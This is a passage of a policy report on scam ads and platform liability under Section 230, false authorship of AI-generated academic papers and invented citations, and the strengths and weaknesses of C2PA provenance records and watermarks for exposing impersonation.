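*Forrest v. Meta* tests whether providing ad tools counts as helping to create an ad. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta in California over ads that used his likeness to promote fake cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that more than 1,000 such ads appeared in Australia between April and November 2023. Meta asked the court to dismiss the case under Section 230. Judge Casey Pitts refused in June 2024 because the parties disputed whether Meta's tools were neutral and open to misuse by anyone, or had contributed to the ads' content.

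The ruling means that a platform can't always end such a case before the other side can demand internal records, and that alone makes scam ads more expensive for the platform. It does not establish that Meta is liable or that all ad tools fall outside Section 230, because the judge had to accept Forrest's factual allegations at that stage.

The argument against immunity is strongest when a platform's own software writes or draws part of an ad. Meta's software, for example, offered Jeff Horwitz a line about living "paycheck to paycheck." If a fraudster accepted a line like that, Meta could hardly claim that someone else had provided all the content.

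It is less clear whether Section 230 protects platforms when their software only chooses who sees an ad. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), an appeals court in New York held that Section 230 protected Facebook's recommendations of other people's content. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeals court in Philadelphia held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own speech. Neither case was about ads, but if courts applied the reasoning in *Anderson* to ad auctions, a platform could be liable for showing a scam to the people most likely to respond, even if the scammer had supplied every word and picture.

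State and territorial governments have tried another approach, suing over Meta's own conduct. In December 2025, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands accused Meta of "knowingly and intentionally" exposing its users to fraud and of profiting from scams. According to Carrier Management, the suit relies on Reuters' reporting, and Meta strongly disagrees with it. Meta's internal documents may help show what the company knew, but Section 230 could still apply if the court decides that the suit is really about displaying other people's ads. Santa Clara County's suit in California faces the same difficulty.

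Congress could settle the matter by changing the law. A bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham would repeal Section 230 two years after it passed. The narrower SCAM Act, from Senators Ruben Gallego and Bernie Moreno, would require platforms to verify advertisers. In June 2026, the House Financial Services Committee advanced bills that would give banks more freedom to fight payment fraud, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026). Those bills would help banks stop payments but would not make platforms pay for anything.

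### The FTC's notice on ad optimisation

On 24 September 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on whether to change its rule against impersonating governments and businesses. It wants to address ad optimisation, the software that decides which version of an ad to show to whom. The FTC writes in its notice that platforms profit from this service "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate", as quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026). According to the summary in Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads*, the arrangement lets technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk", which is the economic case for liability.

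According to *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026), the FTC has not proposed any specific changes and may take some other action instead of updating the rule. Comments closed on 30 November, and as of 5 December the FTC doesn't seem to have announced its next step. The existing rule took 26 months to go from this stage (December 2021) to a final version (February 2024). At the same pace, a new one would arrive in November 2028.

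If a new rule treated each ad as a violation and carried the same maximum penalty as the Take It Down Act, $53,088, then 1,700 ads impersonating a bank could cost a platform $90 million. But the FTC's present rule covers only impersonation of governments and businesses, so an ad impersonating Emily Schuman might still fall outside it. In 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to individuals, but it does not seem to have done so.

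That proposal also raised the question of whether to penalise companies that supply the means of impersonation. EPIC, an American privacy group, supported the idea because such companies can often cut off a scam that depends on them. Szóka and Jung (2024), writing for a technology policy think tank in *TechFreedom Comments FTC Impersonation of Government and Business*, objected that the rule would cut short the debate over how far Section 230 protects AI platforms. Their objection has some force, since Section 230 is an act of Congress and an FTC rule can't override it. A rule on ad optimisation would be safer from legal challenge if it covered what a platform's software adds to an ad rather than the display of the ad itself.

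The FTC could also act without a new rule, but it had not brought a case against Google or Meta when the Atlanta television station WSB-TV interviewed Christopher Mufarrige, an FTC official. He complained that impersonating people online was too easy and that the two companies were doing too little.

### Would platforms remove too much?

A platform that pays for scams but not for mistaken removals has a reason to reject anything doubtful. Suppose a scam ad would cost it $95 in compensation, while an honest ad would earn it $5. By the calculation used earlier for bans, the platform would do best to remove any ad with more than a 5% chance of being a scam. Among ads just above that threshold, about 19 in 20 would be honest. The platform would ignore the cost to honest advertisers, much as Meta's 95% threshold leaves out the cost to victims.

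There is some evidence that companies react this way. In 2018, Congress removed Section 230's protection for sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. Within days of the Senate vote, before the president had signed the law, the classified ads site Craigslist closed its entire personals section, including ads from people only looking for a date. Craigslist said it couldn't take the risk without endangering its other services. Personal ads earned it little, though, so it had less to lose than Meta would by refusing new advertisers.

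Making platforms liable only once an ad is reported avoids the problem for ads that nobody reports, but it encourages platforms to believe false reports. Nearly a third of the requests in the copyright study described earlier were questionable.

Platforms also have options besides running or removing an ad. If a check costing $5 could separate most scammers from honest advertisers, a liable platform would have good reason to use it on doubtful ads. Lawmakers can discourage over-removal by requiring prompt appeals or making platforms compensate advertisers they wrongly ban.

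### Would users become careless?

Britain's results suggest that expecting a refund does little to make people take more risks. If refunds had made people much more careless, the number of cases should have risen after October 2024, but it was lower in the first half of 2025 than a year before. The average loss per case rose by about 22% because losses from investment scams grew by 55%. Some investors may have taken bigger risks because they expected their banks to pay, or investment scams may have become more convincing or more common.

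Most victims also can't count on a full and painless refund. They may have to go to the police, wait for weeks and explain to a bank why they believed a fake celebrity. Even a small deduction, like Britain's £100, gives customers some reason for caution, though £100 matters much less to someone transferring £50,000 than to someone buying concert tickets.

The law can also require a refund before anyone settles who was careless. In October 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a Polish woman who had entered her login details on a fake bank website and lost about €700. Her bank had to refund her immediately, even if it thought she had been grossly negligent, according to the court's *Payment services* (2026). It could then try to recover the money from her, but it had to prove the negligence. The new regulation will let banks delay such refunds for up to 15 business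 days in some cases, according to the law firm Freshfields. The ruling covers payments the customer didn't authorise, so it would not help somebody who authorised a payment to a fake investment fund.

The concern that reimbursed victims will be careless is a weaker objection to making platforms pay, because a law could split the loss. If Meta had to pay 80%, a victim who lost $10,000 would still be $2,000 poorer, and Meta would owe $8,000, which would give it a reason to stop the next ad.

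### Small platforms and honest advertisers

One large claim could ruin a small platform. The average investment fraud loss in FBI data is $118,500, about 12% of annual revenue for a site that sells $1 million of ads a year. Such a site might refuse financial ads or need insurance, while Meta could absorb thousands of similar claims. Britain had similar concerns about smaller payment firms, which were part of the reason it cut the planned limit on bank refunds from £415,000 to £85,000 shortly before the rule began.

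The EU applies its platform rule only to large platforms and search engines. This protects small companies but may send some scammers to them. Scammers would probably reach fewer victims on small platforms, which have fewer users, so exempting these platforms at first seems a reasonable compromise. A regulator could withdraw the exemption from any small platform that began to attract many scams.

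Platforms may also try to pass the cost to honest advertisers. After Britain began taxing digital services in 2020, Google added a 2% fee to the price of ads shown there. But that tax rises with every ad Google sells, whereas a platform can reduce its liability for scams by selling fewer ads to scammers. A competitor with better checks would also have lower costs to pass on. A fine for past conduct gives a platform even less reason to raise prices, because it owes the same amount however many ads it sells next year.

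Removing scammers also takes bidders out of the auction. In the earlier example, the carmaker paid $12 per thousand views with the scammer in the auction and $10 without. If the platform then added a 5% surcharge to cover its liability, the carmaker would pay $10.50, which is $1.50 less than before. An advertiser who never competed with scammers would pay the surcharge without getting that saving.

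## How do false papers enter scholarly indexes, and what would keep them out?

False authorship means publishing a paper under the name of a real person who neither wrote nor approved it. Once the paper is on a website that looks like a journal's, a scholarly index may list it beside that person's real work, free of charge and without asking them. Someone who places a scam ad, by contrast, has to buy space from a platform, which can check the buyer and in some countries may have to pay for the damage.

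### The article Diomidis Spinellis didn't write

In September 2024, a colleague asked Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering in Athens, to summarise his article "Global Business Strategies in the Digital Age" for a newsletter. The colleague had found it through Google Scholar, but Spinellis hadn't written it. The Global International Journal of Innovative Research (GIJIR) had published it in December 2023 under his name and university, with a valid DOI. The article referred to empirical evidence that it didn't contain, and its text never cited the works in its reference list.

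Spinellis (2025), in *False authorship*, examined the rest of the journal. He downloaded all 220 articles and treated a lack of in-text citations as a sign of AI writing, since ChatGPT had trouble producing correct ones. The journal's authors normally put citations in brackets, so he used a program to rank the articles by the number of brackets before the reference list. He read the 53 articles with the fewest brackets and the ten with the most. He judged at least 48 of the 53 to be mostly AI-generated, and all ten of the others to be human work.

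As a further test, Spinellis ran about a tenth of the 53 and half of the ten through Turnitin, a commercial AI-writing detector. The suspicious articles scored between 82% and 100%, and the others scored below 20%. This agreement is reassuring, but formulaic human prose could mislead both a reader and a detector. He also chose articles at the two extremes, where AI and human writing should be easiest to tell apart, and did not read the 157 in between. His results therefore suggest that at least 22% of the one journal he studied was AI-generated, but they don't establish the full share.

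Spinellis found three types of paper in GIJIR:

- AI-generated papers under the names of researchers who had nothing to do with them
- AI-generated papers whose named authors took part, probably to lengthen their CVs
- papers that people wrote and published under their own names

*Identity Theft in Academia* (Dominy, 2026) describes false authorship as the predominant type, but Spinellis's data contradict this. Spinellis found papers with false authorship only among the journal's first 52 articles, so they make up less than a quarter of the total.

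The false papers stopped once the journal had a few issues to show potential customers, which suggests that they were meant to attract those customers. The first five articles in the first issue carried the names of researchers at American universities, and two researchers named in later articles had been dead for years. The contact addresses were often wrong or were Gmail accounts, so a reader with a question would not have reached the real professor.

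### How other victims found out

Spinellis learned of the article published under his name about nine months after it appeared. Other victims have also had to rely on colleagues or automatic alerts, because a journal that falsely lists someone as an author has no reason to contact them.

*Are you a blissfully unaware author of an article you never wrote?*, a blog post from Uppsala University's Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, describes four researchers who began to get questions about a new study of children with cancer that they were said to have done but hadn't. The article mentioned no ethical approval or funding and didn't say where the research had taken place. Readers who believed it might have thought the four had experimented on sick children without permission. The researchers wrote to the journal and got no reply, so one of them published an account of the case to warn other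 journals.

In April 2026, the cardiologist Eric Topol found his name on a paper about AI in digital health. Five of the six listed authors had never seen it, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal goes dark after impersonating Eric Topol and others*, and reporters could find no researcher who matched the sixth. One of the five, Michael Matheny, had heard about the paper from a colleague. The publisher claimed to be British but was not in the British company register, and its homepage resembled the one used by Springer Nature, a large publisher.

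Topol told his hundreds of thousands of followers on X that the paper was fraudulent, and the publicity got the journal's website closed by the evening. But it also spread an unchecked accusation, because he had written that the journal's three editors "should be reported", as quoted in Telecare Aware's *Even famous doctors have their identity stolen*. The journal had used the names of at least two of them, Zarnie Khadjesari and Angelo Rossi-Mori, without permission, and Khadjesari had to defend herself in public.

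Alan Said, a computer scientist in Gothenburg, learned from a Google Scholar notification that the American International Journal of Research and Innovation had published a new paper under his name. *‘AI Slop’ Papers Published Under Prominent Academics’ Names* (Asaf, 2026) reports that Said then found two more journals with the same editor in chief and similar graphics. One had published dozens of papers under the names of well-known academics, including Fei-Fei Li and Christopher Manning of Stanford. All three journals registered their web addresses in 2026, yet their sites list papers dated years earlier.

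Manning had already seen two other false papers under his name, in journals outside this group, according to 机器之心's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026). NBC News' *Academic journals publishing fake AI generated stories* (2026) describes another network, which had published more than a hundred AI-generated papers in a few months. One of those papers appeared on the Google Scholar profile of Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University. A single gang seems unlikely to be behind all of these false papers.

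### Who profits when the named author doesn't?

Pär Segerdahl, who wrote the Uppsala post, points out that a cheating researcher would have put their own name on the cancer study. The journal is more likely to benefit, because it can use respected names to attract researchers who pay to publish. Journals that take such fees without proper quality control are called predatory journals.

GIJIR's list price is $500 per article. If a false paper costs $2 to generate, as estimated earlier, one extra customer pays for 250 of them. The journal published 168 more articles after the false ones stopped. At full price, these would have brought in $84,000, but some authors may have paid less or nothing, and it's unclear how many submitted because of the borrowed names. The three journals Said found charge less. Two advertise a fee of $200 for papers by five or more non-Indian authors. The third charges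 $80 for up to four authors but only $10 for five or more.

People who buy authorship get a publication to show a university that counts them. One GIJIR author told Spinellis that the editors may publish a finished article first and then invite a researcher to become its corresponding author. Richardson et al. describe a larger trade in which "paper mills" mass-produce poor or fabricated research and brokers connect them with publishers. AI makes the text cheaper to produce, but Spinellis expects the mills to survive by selling what customers would find harder to fake alone, such as raw data, peer reviews and citations.

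A seller of citations can also use false papers, and then the beneficiary appears in the reference list instead of the author list. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes how three computer scientists found a reworded copy of their own preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. The copy listed six authors who didn't exist, three of them with the same affiliations as the real ones. Many of its references were unrelated to its subject. One conference paper by a researcher in China had collected 91 citations, nearly all from preprint servers and at least 15 from similar fakes.

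That researcher denies any involvement and says he reported the fakes himself. That may be true, since someone could order false citations to make a rival look dishonest. A long list of suspicious citations therefore doesn't establish that the person who appears to benefit paid for them.

### Why false papers can last longer than ads

A false paper earns far less per hour than a scam ad, but it costs almost nothing to keep online. If one false paper brings a journal an extra $200 fee every six months, its hourly margin, m, is less than five cents, about a thousandth of the $50 in the earlier ad example. But with a restart cost, F, of $2, it breaks even in about 44 hours. Even if the journal needs 50 false papers to bring in that fee, each has to stay up for only three months to break even. The one published under Spinellis's name was online for about nine months before he knew of it.

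The publisher of a false paper can wait for years at no extra cost, unlike the buyer of an unsuccessful ad. Removing false papers within one month instead of nine would spare the victims much trouble, but it might not make the practice unprofitable.

The restart cost can be even lower than $2, because a journal can reuse the same paper. After Said complained, the journal left the paper online and replaced his name with someone else's. Two days later, the paper had a third name. It's unclear whether the replacements were customers or more victims.

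### How many false papers are there?

Nobody has counted papers with falsely named authors across all journals. Existing counts cover AI-generated papers more generally, and each relies on a particular clue to identify them.

An early study, *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* (2024), searched for phrases that ChatGPT often leaves in its answers, such as "as of my last knowledge update". It found 139 questionable papers, some of them in established journals. This method catches only people who forget to delete the phrase. Most of the 139 papers probably carried the names of the people who submitted them, so they are weak evidence about impersonation, but they showed that Google Scholar was already listing such papers alongside reputable research.

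Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, used a different clue. When asked to invent an expert, a language model tends to reuse a few names, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. The researchers searched academic databases for these names and noticed two journals that don't exist. They then searched Zenodo, a free repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, for the journals' titles and found 1,655 bogus records with real DOIs. The papers were dated 2020 to 2023, but 99% of the DOIs dated from March and April 2026. Somebody had apparently automated the uploads, at more than 25 a day.

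Brzozowski and Chung call all these records "ghost-authored". They show that the journals and dates are false, but their evidence doesn't rule out that some records carry real researchers' names. The most frequent author name, Elena Vasquez, appears on only 77 records. Inventing an author isn't impersonation, but anyone could use the same method to impersonate a real researcher by entering that person's name. Maiberg (2026) notes in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* that a free Zenodo account is enough to create a DOI.

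### References to papers that don't exist

A researcher can also get credit for a paper that nobody wrote. AI writing tools sometimes invent references, often using the names of real experts in the field. If an author leaves an invented reference in a bibliography, an index may treat it as evidence that the work exists.

In *Authorship and Involuntary Attribution*, Sandvik describes finding a reference in an edited book to an article attributed to her. The reference gave a plausible title, a respected journal, a volume and page numbers, and she searched her old files in case she had forgotten writing the article. The journal confirmed that it had never published it, but Google Scholar listed it as a work with one citation. Correcting the book would not necessarily delete that entry, and anyone who copied the reference would add another citation.

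Other researchers have received requests for copies of papers they never wrote. Information for Practice's *Journal submissions riddled with AI-created fake citations* (2026) mentions a lecturer who wanted to give his students a nonexistent 2023 paper attributed to Charles Hodges and Stephanie Moore. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that Sarah Richardson instead learned of an invented reference to her work from the editor of Disability Studies Quarterly.

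These references are much more common than documented cases of false authorship. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two large counts. The first, published in The Lancet, found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers, or about one in every 900 papers checked. Its lead author, Maxim Topaz, told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the rate had risen from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. When his team checked, 98.4% of the affected papers had not been corrected or retracted. Topaz began the project after an AI tool added an invented reference to his own commentary and a journal editor caught it.

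The second count, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), is far higher. It estimates that about 147,000 invented references entered four collections of papers in 2025. For PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz's team used, it estimates 8,140 in August 2025 alone, twice what his team found over more than three years. The gap probably comes from the methods. Topaz's team checked references that had a DOI or a PubMed number, which many invented ones lack. The larger study estimated how many more references than usual matched no known work, which could include some real but obscure publications. It also projected the trend up to August over the rest of the year.

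Small errors in citation-checking software can account for most of the phantom references it reports. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were phantoms. After correcting how the software extracted references, the researchers put the rate at 0.14%.

Invented references need a different remedy from false authorship. Most of them probably come from carelessness, so making impersonation harder wouldn't prevent them. A journal can instead look up every reference before publication and ask the author about any it can't find.

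### What happens after a complaint

Spinellis discussed the article on X, asked for advice on an academic forum and wrote to the journal's other authors. A few days later, the whole site disappeared, including the genuine research on it. When it returned, the article under his name was gone, but those falsely attributed to other people were still there, so the removal helped only the victim who had complained.

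The article's DOI survived, as did all the journal's other DOIs at the time of Spinellis's study. Crossref keeps DOIs permanently, which makes sense for a retracted paper because readers should be able to find the retraction notice. But a fraudulent publisher is unlikely to add a notice that the named author is a victim. Spinellis points out that even an honest retraction would leave the victim with a retraction under their name.

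The article also remained in Google Scholar, where it was the first result for "Spinellis business", with a link to a copy on Semantic Scholar, another index. The Internet Archive had saved a copy too, which is useful as evidence. According to Dominy, the article had been cited three times by the time Spinellis found it. At least eight GIJIR articles have been cited, one of them in conference proceedings from Springer Nature, and deleting the articles doesn't remove those citations.

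In Topol's case, the DOI led to Zenodo, which withdrew the record, citing copyright infringement. A reader who followed the link therefore would not learn that Topol hadn't written the paper. Google still listed the defunct publisher, and Google's chatbot Gemini described it as an independent academic publisher.

Said complained to the company that had registered the journal's web address. It told him the article was gone, but only his name had been removed. A domain registrar can shut down a whole site but can't edit a page, and it may have little interest in investigating who wrote a paper.

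Index operators could do more to keep false papers out, but they don't always respond to requests. *Fake scientific journals are here to stay* (2025) describes hijacked journals, which are copies of real journals' websites that collect fees from authors who mistake them for the originals. Many of the real publishers asked Google and Google Scholar to remove or demote the copies and got no response. Manning publicly asked Google Scholar to stop indexing journals like the ones that had used his name.

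Removal is easier when the host can check the complaint for itself. Anyone can check a plagiarism complaint by comparing the paper with the original, but to check a complaint about false authorship, the host has to establish that the complainant is the real researcher and had no part in the paper. SSRN, a preprint server owned by the publisher Elsevier, removed 11 of the 15 fakes in the citation case for plagiarism, and the last four after Retraction Watch asked about them.

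### Checks before a paper is listed

Although a dishonest author can deceive an honest journal, the journal itself seems to have been the impersonator in most of the cases above. Checks that journals carry out can't stop such a journal, because it can skip them.

| Check | Dishonest author, honest journal | Dishonest journal |
|---|---|---|
| Email to every named author | Needs an address that looks like the victim's | No obstacle |
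| ORCID sign-in by every author | Needs the victim's account or a false one | No obstacle unless a DOI agency or index requires it |
| Conditions on DOIs | Little effect | May lose DOIs for all its titles |
| Identity check at a preprint server | Needs a false identity | Matters only if it posts papers there |
| Selection by an index | Little effect | Needs a convincing publication record |

**Emails to all authors.** An editor can email every named author and wait for each to confirm authorship. This takes little effort, but the editor must find the addresses independently, because an impersonator can supply a Gmail account in the victim's name. A university address is better evidence, though Retraction Watch warned in *Weekend reads* (2025) that such addresses no longer reliably keep out fake peer reviewers. The check may delay papers with hundreds of authors or with co-authors who have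 changed jobs. Editors also need an exception for co-authors who died before publication.

An ORCID is a free identifier that distinguishes a researcher from others with the same name. A journal can require each author to sign in to their ORCID account instead of letting one person type in everyone's details. But anyone can open an account under any name, so this requirement alone adds almost nothing to F.

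Spinellis proposes checking the identity of each ORCID account holder and letting only that person link a paper's DOI to the account. Universities would confirm where people work. If Crossref had required this, GIJIR could not have registered the article under his name without breaking into his account or passing an identity check as him.

Identity checks could work better here than they do for ads. A scam advertiser can use anybody's identity, so it can buy the cheapest one available. To list Fei-Fei Li as an author, a journal would need documents in her name, and it would need a different set for every other professor it lists. If each set cost $200, the break-even lifetime in the example above would rise from 44 hours to about six months.

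A strict verification rule would shut out researchers who lack accepted documents, write under a pseudonym for their safety or don't want to give a private organisation their passport. Spinellis also suggests a milder version, in which anyone can still register a paper but only verified ones carry a mark. This would make impersonation harder only if readers and index operators distrust papers without the mark.

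JMIR Publications, a digital health publisher, is helping to build opensci.id, a registry of verified researchers. Journals could check a manuscript's authors against the registry and look more closely at any who don't match. Dominy's favourable description of it appeared in one of JMIR's own journals, and there seem to be no results yet.

**Conditions on DOIs.** GIJIR's publisher registers DOIs for eleven titles through one Crossref membership. If Crossref ended that membership after proof of false authorship, none of the eleven could register new papers. The publisher would lose far more than the $2 cost of an article, but honest authors in those journals would also suffer. The publisher might then rejoin under another name or use Zenodo, as the journal in the Topol case did.

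Zenodo could have stopped all 1,655 bogus records by checking whether the journals existed, but next time the uploader could leave out the journal's name or register a real journal. GIJIR had a valid ISSN, the standard serial number for journals. Limiting uploads from new accounts would force an automated operation to open more accounts, but would also inconvenience a small journal archiving its back issues. A paper can also appear in Google Scholar without a DOI.

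**Preprint servers.** The fakes in the SSRN case had invented authors, and the first authors mostly used Outlook addresses or false university ones. Checking uploaders' identities would make it harder to post dozens of fakes and easier to ban whoever did it, but it would not prove that the other named authors had agreed to be listed. A server that requires a university address should give independent researchers another way to qualify, such as a recommendation from an established author.

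The preprint server arXiv now bans authors for a year if it catches them submitting AI-generated work, according to Maiberg. When a paper is submitted under someone else's name, arXiv has to make sure it bans the uploader, or the victim of the impersonation could lose the right to post real papers.

**Selection by indexes.** Selective indexes burden a dishonest journal the most, because it must look respectable for years before they accept it. GIJIR was in Google Scholar but not in the Directory of Open Access Journals, which reviews journals before listing them. The journals in the Said case displayed papers older than their own web addresses, perhaps to fake such a history, but an index can check when an address was registered. Hijacked journals avoid the wait by copying a journal that an index has already accepted. Retraction Watch lists more than 300 hijacked journals, and articles from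 a few have entered bibliographic databases.

If Google Scholar became as selective, it would lose many theses, reports, preprints and papers from new or small journals. That would particularly hurt researchers who can't afford subscription databases, and fields such as computer science, where much of the important work appears at conferences.

Google Scholar could keep its broad search but add a paper to a researcher's profile only after the researcher approves it. It already emailed Said about his supposed paper, and this rule would have kept the false paper off Dhar's profile. People could still find the paper by searching, and researchers without a profile would get no protection. But the change would not exclude anyone from the index, and journals would gain less from using a researcher's name falsely if the paper never appeared among that person's real work.

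## Can provenance records and watermarks raise an impersonator's costs?

If papers appear on a Google Scholar profile only after the researcher approves them, the researcher doesn't need to look for papers wrongly attributed to them. Platforms could use marks on pictures and videos to apply a similar rule to ads. At present, though, they mostly use these marks to label content as AI-made, and they don't penalize files without them.

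A provenance record is signed data attached to a file to record who or what made the file and how it was edited. A watermark is a signal hidden in generated content that a matching detector can find.

### How a provenance record works

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group founded in 2021. Its leading members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Suppose the Financial Times publishes a genuine video of Martin Wolf. In outline, following Wersényi and Koech (2026), in *Content Credentials*, the process has five steps:

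1. Software calculates a hash, a short code that depends on every byte of the video. Similar pictures have similar fingerprints, but changing a single pixel alters about half the bits of a hash.
2. The software lists facts about the file, called assertions, such as which program made it and whether anyone used AI. The hash is one of them.
3. It ties the assertions together in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which usually travels inside the file.
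4. A certificate from a recognised authority links the signer to a public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. A separate service can confirm the time of signing.
5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, and checks the signature and certificate.

If an editor later crops the video in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest and keeps the old one, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials*. If somebody alters the video in a program that doesn't support it, the hashes no longer match and the check fails.

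A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact file. The key normally belongs to a tool rather than a person. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, explains that a publisher that wants to add its own name needs a second certificate, which costs hundreds to a few thousand dollars a year.

The signature doesn't prove that the content is true or that the people in it agreed to appear. If the person who altered Emily Schuman's selfie used an AI tool that signs its output, the ad could have started out with a valid record of the alteration, but that record would not have shown whether she had endorsed the drug.

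A provenance record is also easy to lose. IPTC describes it as "removable by design", since many ordinary programs delete attached data to save space or protect privacy.

### How a watermark works

A watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it can survive when a website deletes the attached data. Google adds its SynthID watermark to images from its Gemini models alongside a C2PA record, and OpenAI has announced that it will adopt SynthID. Makers of watermarking systems keep their methods secret because outsiders could otherwise work out how to defeat them.

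In a simplified watermark, a secret key selects 100 tiny features of a picture, such as whether one patch is slightly brighter than its neighbour, and assigns each a 0 or a 1. The generator adjusts the picture until all 100 features match the key, with changes too small to see. The detector uses the same key to count the matches. An unmarked picture should match about 50 features by chance, like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. A marked picture starts with 100 matches but loses some when a website compresses it or a user edits it.

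The detector's operator has to decide how many matches are enough. If the threshold is t, the chance that an unmarked picture reaches it is

P(X ≥ t) = [C(100, t) + C(100, t + 1) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2^100

where C(100, t) is the number of ways to choose t features out of 100. This chance is the false-positive rate. The table shows what it means for a platform that receives 100 million unmarked pictures a day. The last column assumes that heavy editing has left each feature of a marked picture with a 70% chance of matching.

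| Matches required | False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Damaged marks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.18% | About 180,000 | 88% |
| 70 | 0.004% | About 3,900 | 55% |
| 75 | 0.00003% | About 28 | 16% |

A platform that wants very few false positives therefore misses most of the damaged marks. Using more features helps. With 400 features and a threshold of 240, the false-positive rate would be about the same as in the middle row, but the detector would find nearly all the damaged marks. However, it is hard to fit that many features into a picture without making them visible or fragile.

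Real detectors are usually neural networks, and nobody can calculate their error rates this neatly, so their makers have to measure the rates on large numbers of real pictures. IPTC warns that every current system produces both false alarms and misses.

Text can also carry a watermark. In one common design, a secret key marks about half of all possible next words as favoured at each point, and the model chooses favoured words slightly more often than it otherwise would. An unmarked paper of 4,000 words should contain about 2,000 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 32. A count of 2,200, or 55%, is more than six standard deviations above that, too many to be plausibly due to chance. A long false paper would be easier to test than a short email.

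False authorship is wrong because the named researcher never approved the paper, but a text watermark shows only that AI wrote or reworded the text. Masnick (2026) objects to the watermark Anthropic introduced for its models' text under the EU's new rules, because people with disabilities and people writing in a second language use the same tools legitimately. A journal that rejected every watermarked manuscript would turn away many such researchers, and an impersonator could still submit a paper from a model without a watermark.

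### Tools that add no mark

Provenance records and watermarks don't expose an impersonator whose tool doesn't add them. The nearly 35,000 deepfake models that earlier researchers found on Civitai were free to download, and people who run a model on their own computer can decide whether it marks its output. If they leave the marks out, a C2PA checker will find no record in the fake and a SynthID detector will find no watermark. Both would also find nothing in an ordinary holiday photo, so a missing mark doesn't show that an image is fake.

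This is why the standard's supporters increasingly present it as a way to prove that real footage is real. Quinn (2025), in *C2PA and Media Provenance updates*, argues on IPTC's behalf that this is easier than detecting fakes. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, describes the same shift from detecting fakes to proving that footage is real, using the wartime experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster.

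A newspaper that signs its videos can prove which ones it published. But the victims of the Wolf ads had no reason to look for the newspaper's signature. They saw a familiar face in a feed, where even a genuine clip would probably have had no visible signature.

### How well the marks resist attack

Researchers have repeatedly shown that a determined attacker can remove watermarks. In 2025, the winning team in a contest at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, reported removing 95.7% of the watermarks from its test pictures with almost no loss of quality. We can't infer from this how SynthID would have fared. Most scammers are less skilled than the contestants, but they can use removal tools written by someone more skilled.

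Attackers can also make real content look fake. Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online* gives the example of a genuine picture of a crowd. A subtle change could lead a checking tool to classify the picture as AI-generated, and politicians could then cite that label to dismiss real evidence of the crowd's size. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* recommends research into displays that distinguish high-confidence signals from weaker ones.

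Signing devices can fail too. *Faking Is Free*, an AI-assisted blog post by rawveg, reports that a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture as a photograph in September 2025. Nikon suspended its signing service and later said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, so photographers who had used the service honestly also lost their proof. Common checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates by default, so they could go on accepting the fake.

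The most serious criticism is of the standard itself. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed its core protocols with formal methods, which use mathematical proof to test whether a system has the security properties its designers intended. They found that the specifications don't achieve their stated security goals, and they consider the system too unreliable for high-stakes uses. Krawetz isn't neutral, since he has developed a competing scheme, but other experts can check the proofs.

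IPTC responds to the general charge that C2PA records can be hacked by noting that they use the same kind of cryptography as online banking. It says later versions fixed some early problems, for example by requiring secure timestamps. That is a fair answer to those problems, but sound cryptography can't make up for a flaw in how a protocol uses it, so IPTC's response doesn't address the criticism from Golaszewski and colleagues.

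The American research institute RAND makes a broader critique in "Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security". *Digital Provenance*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, cites it for the warning that people expect more security from provenance than it can deliver. Supporters concede much of this. IPTC tells news publishers that C2PA does not detect deepfakes or verify accuracy. Ibrahim (2026), who works for the authentication company Truepic, writes in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* that the technology is "not a silver bullet".

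The two sides therefore disagree less about what a record proves than about whether it is worth relying on before most files have one.

### Do platforms show the marks?

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested platforms' AI labels in 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from theirs.

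In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. According to an analysis by IPTC (2026), many of the remaining failures occurred because most platforms looked for only one of two kinds of metadata. Google and OpenAI put a C2PA record in their files, while Meta's AI tool used an older data field that IPTC had designed for photographs.

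| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from Google and OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Content from OpenAI and Meta, but not Google's version of C2PA |
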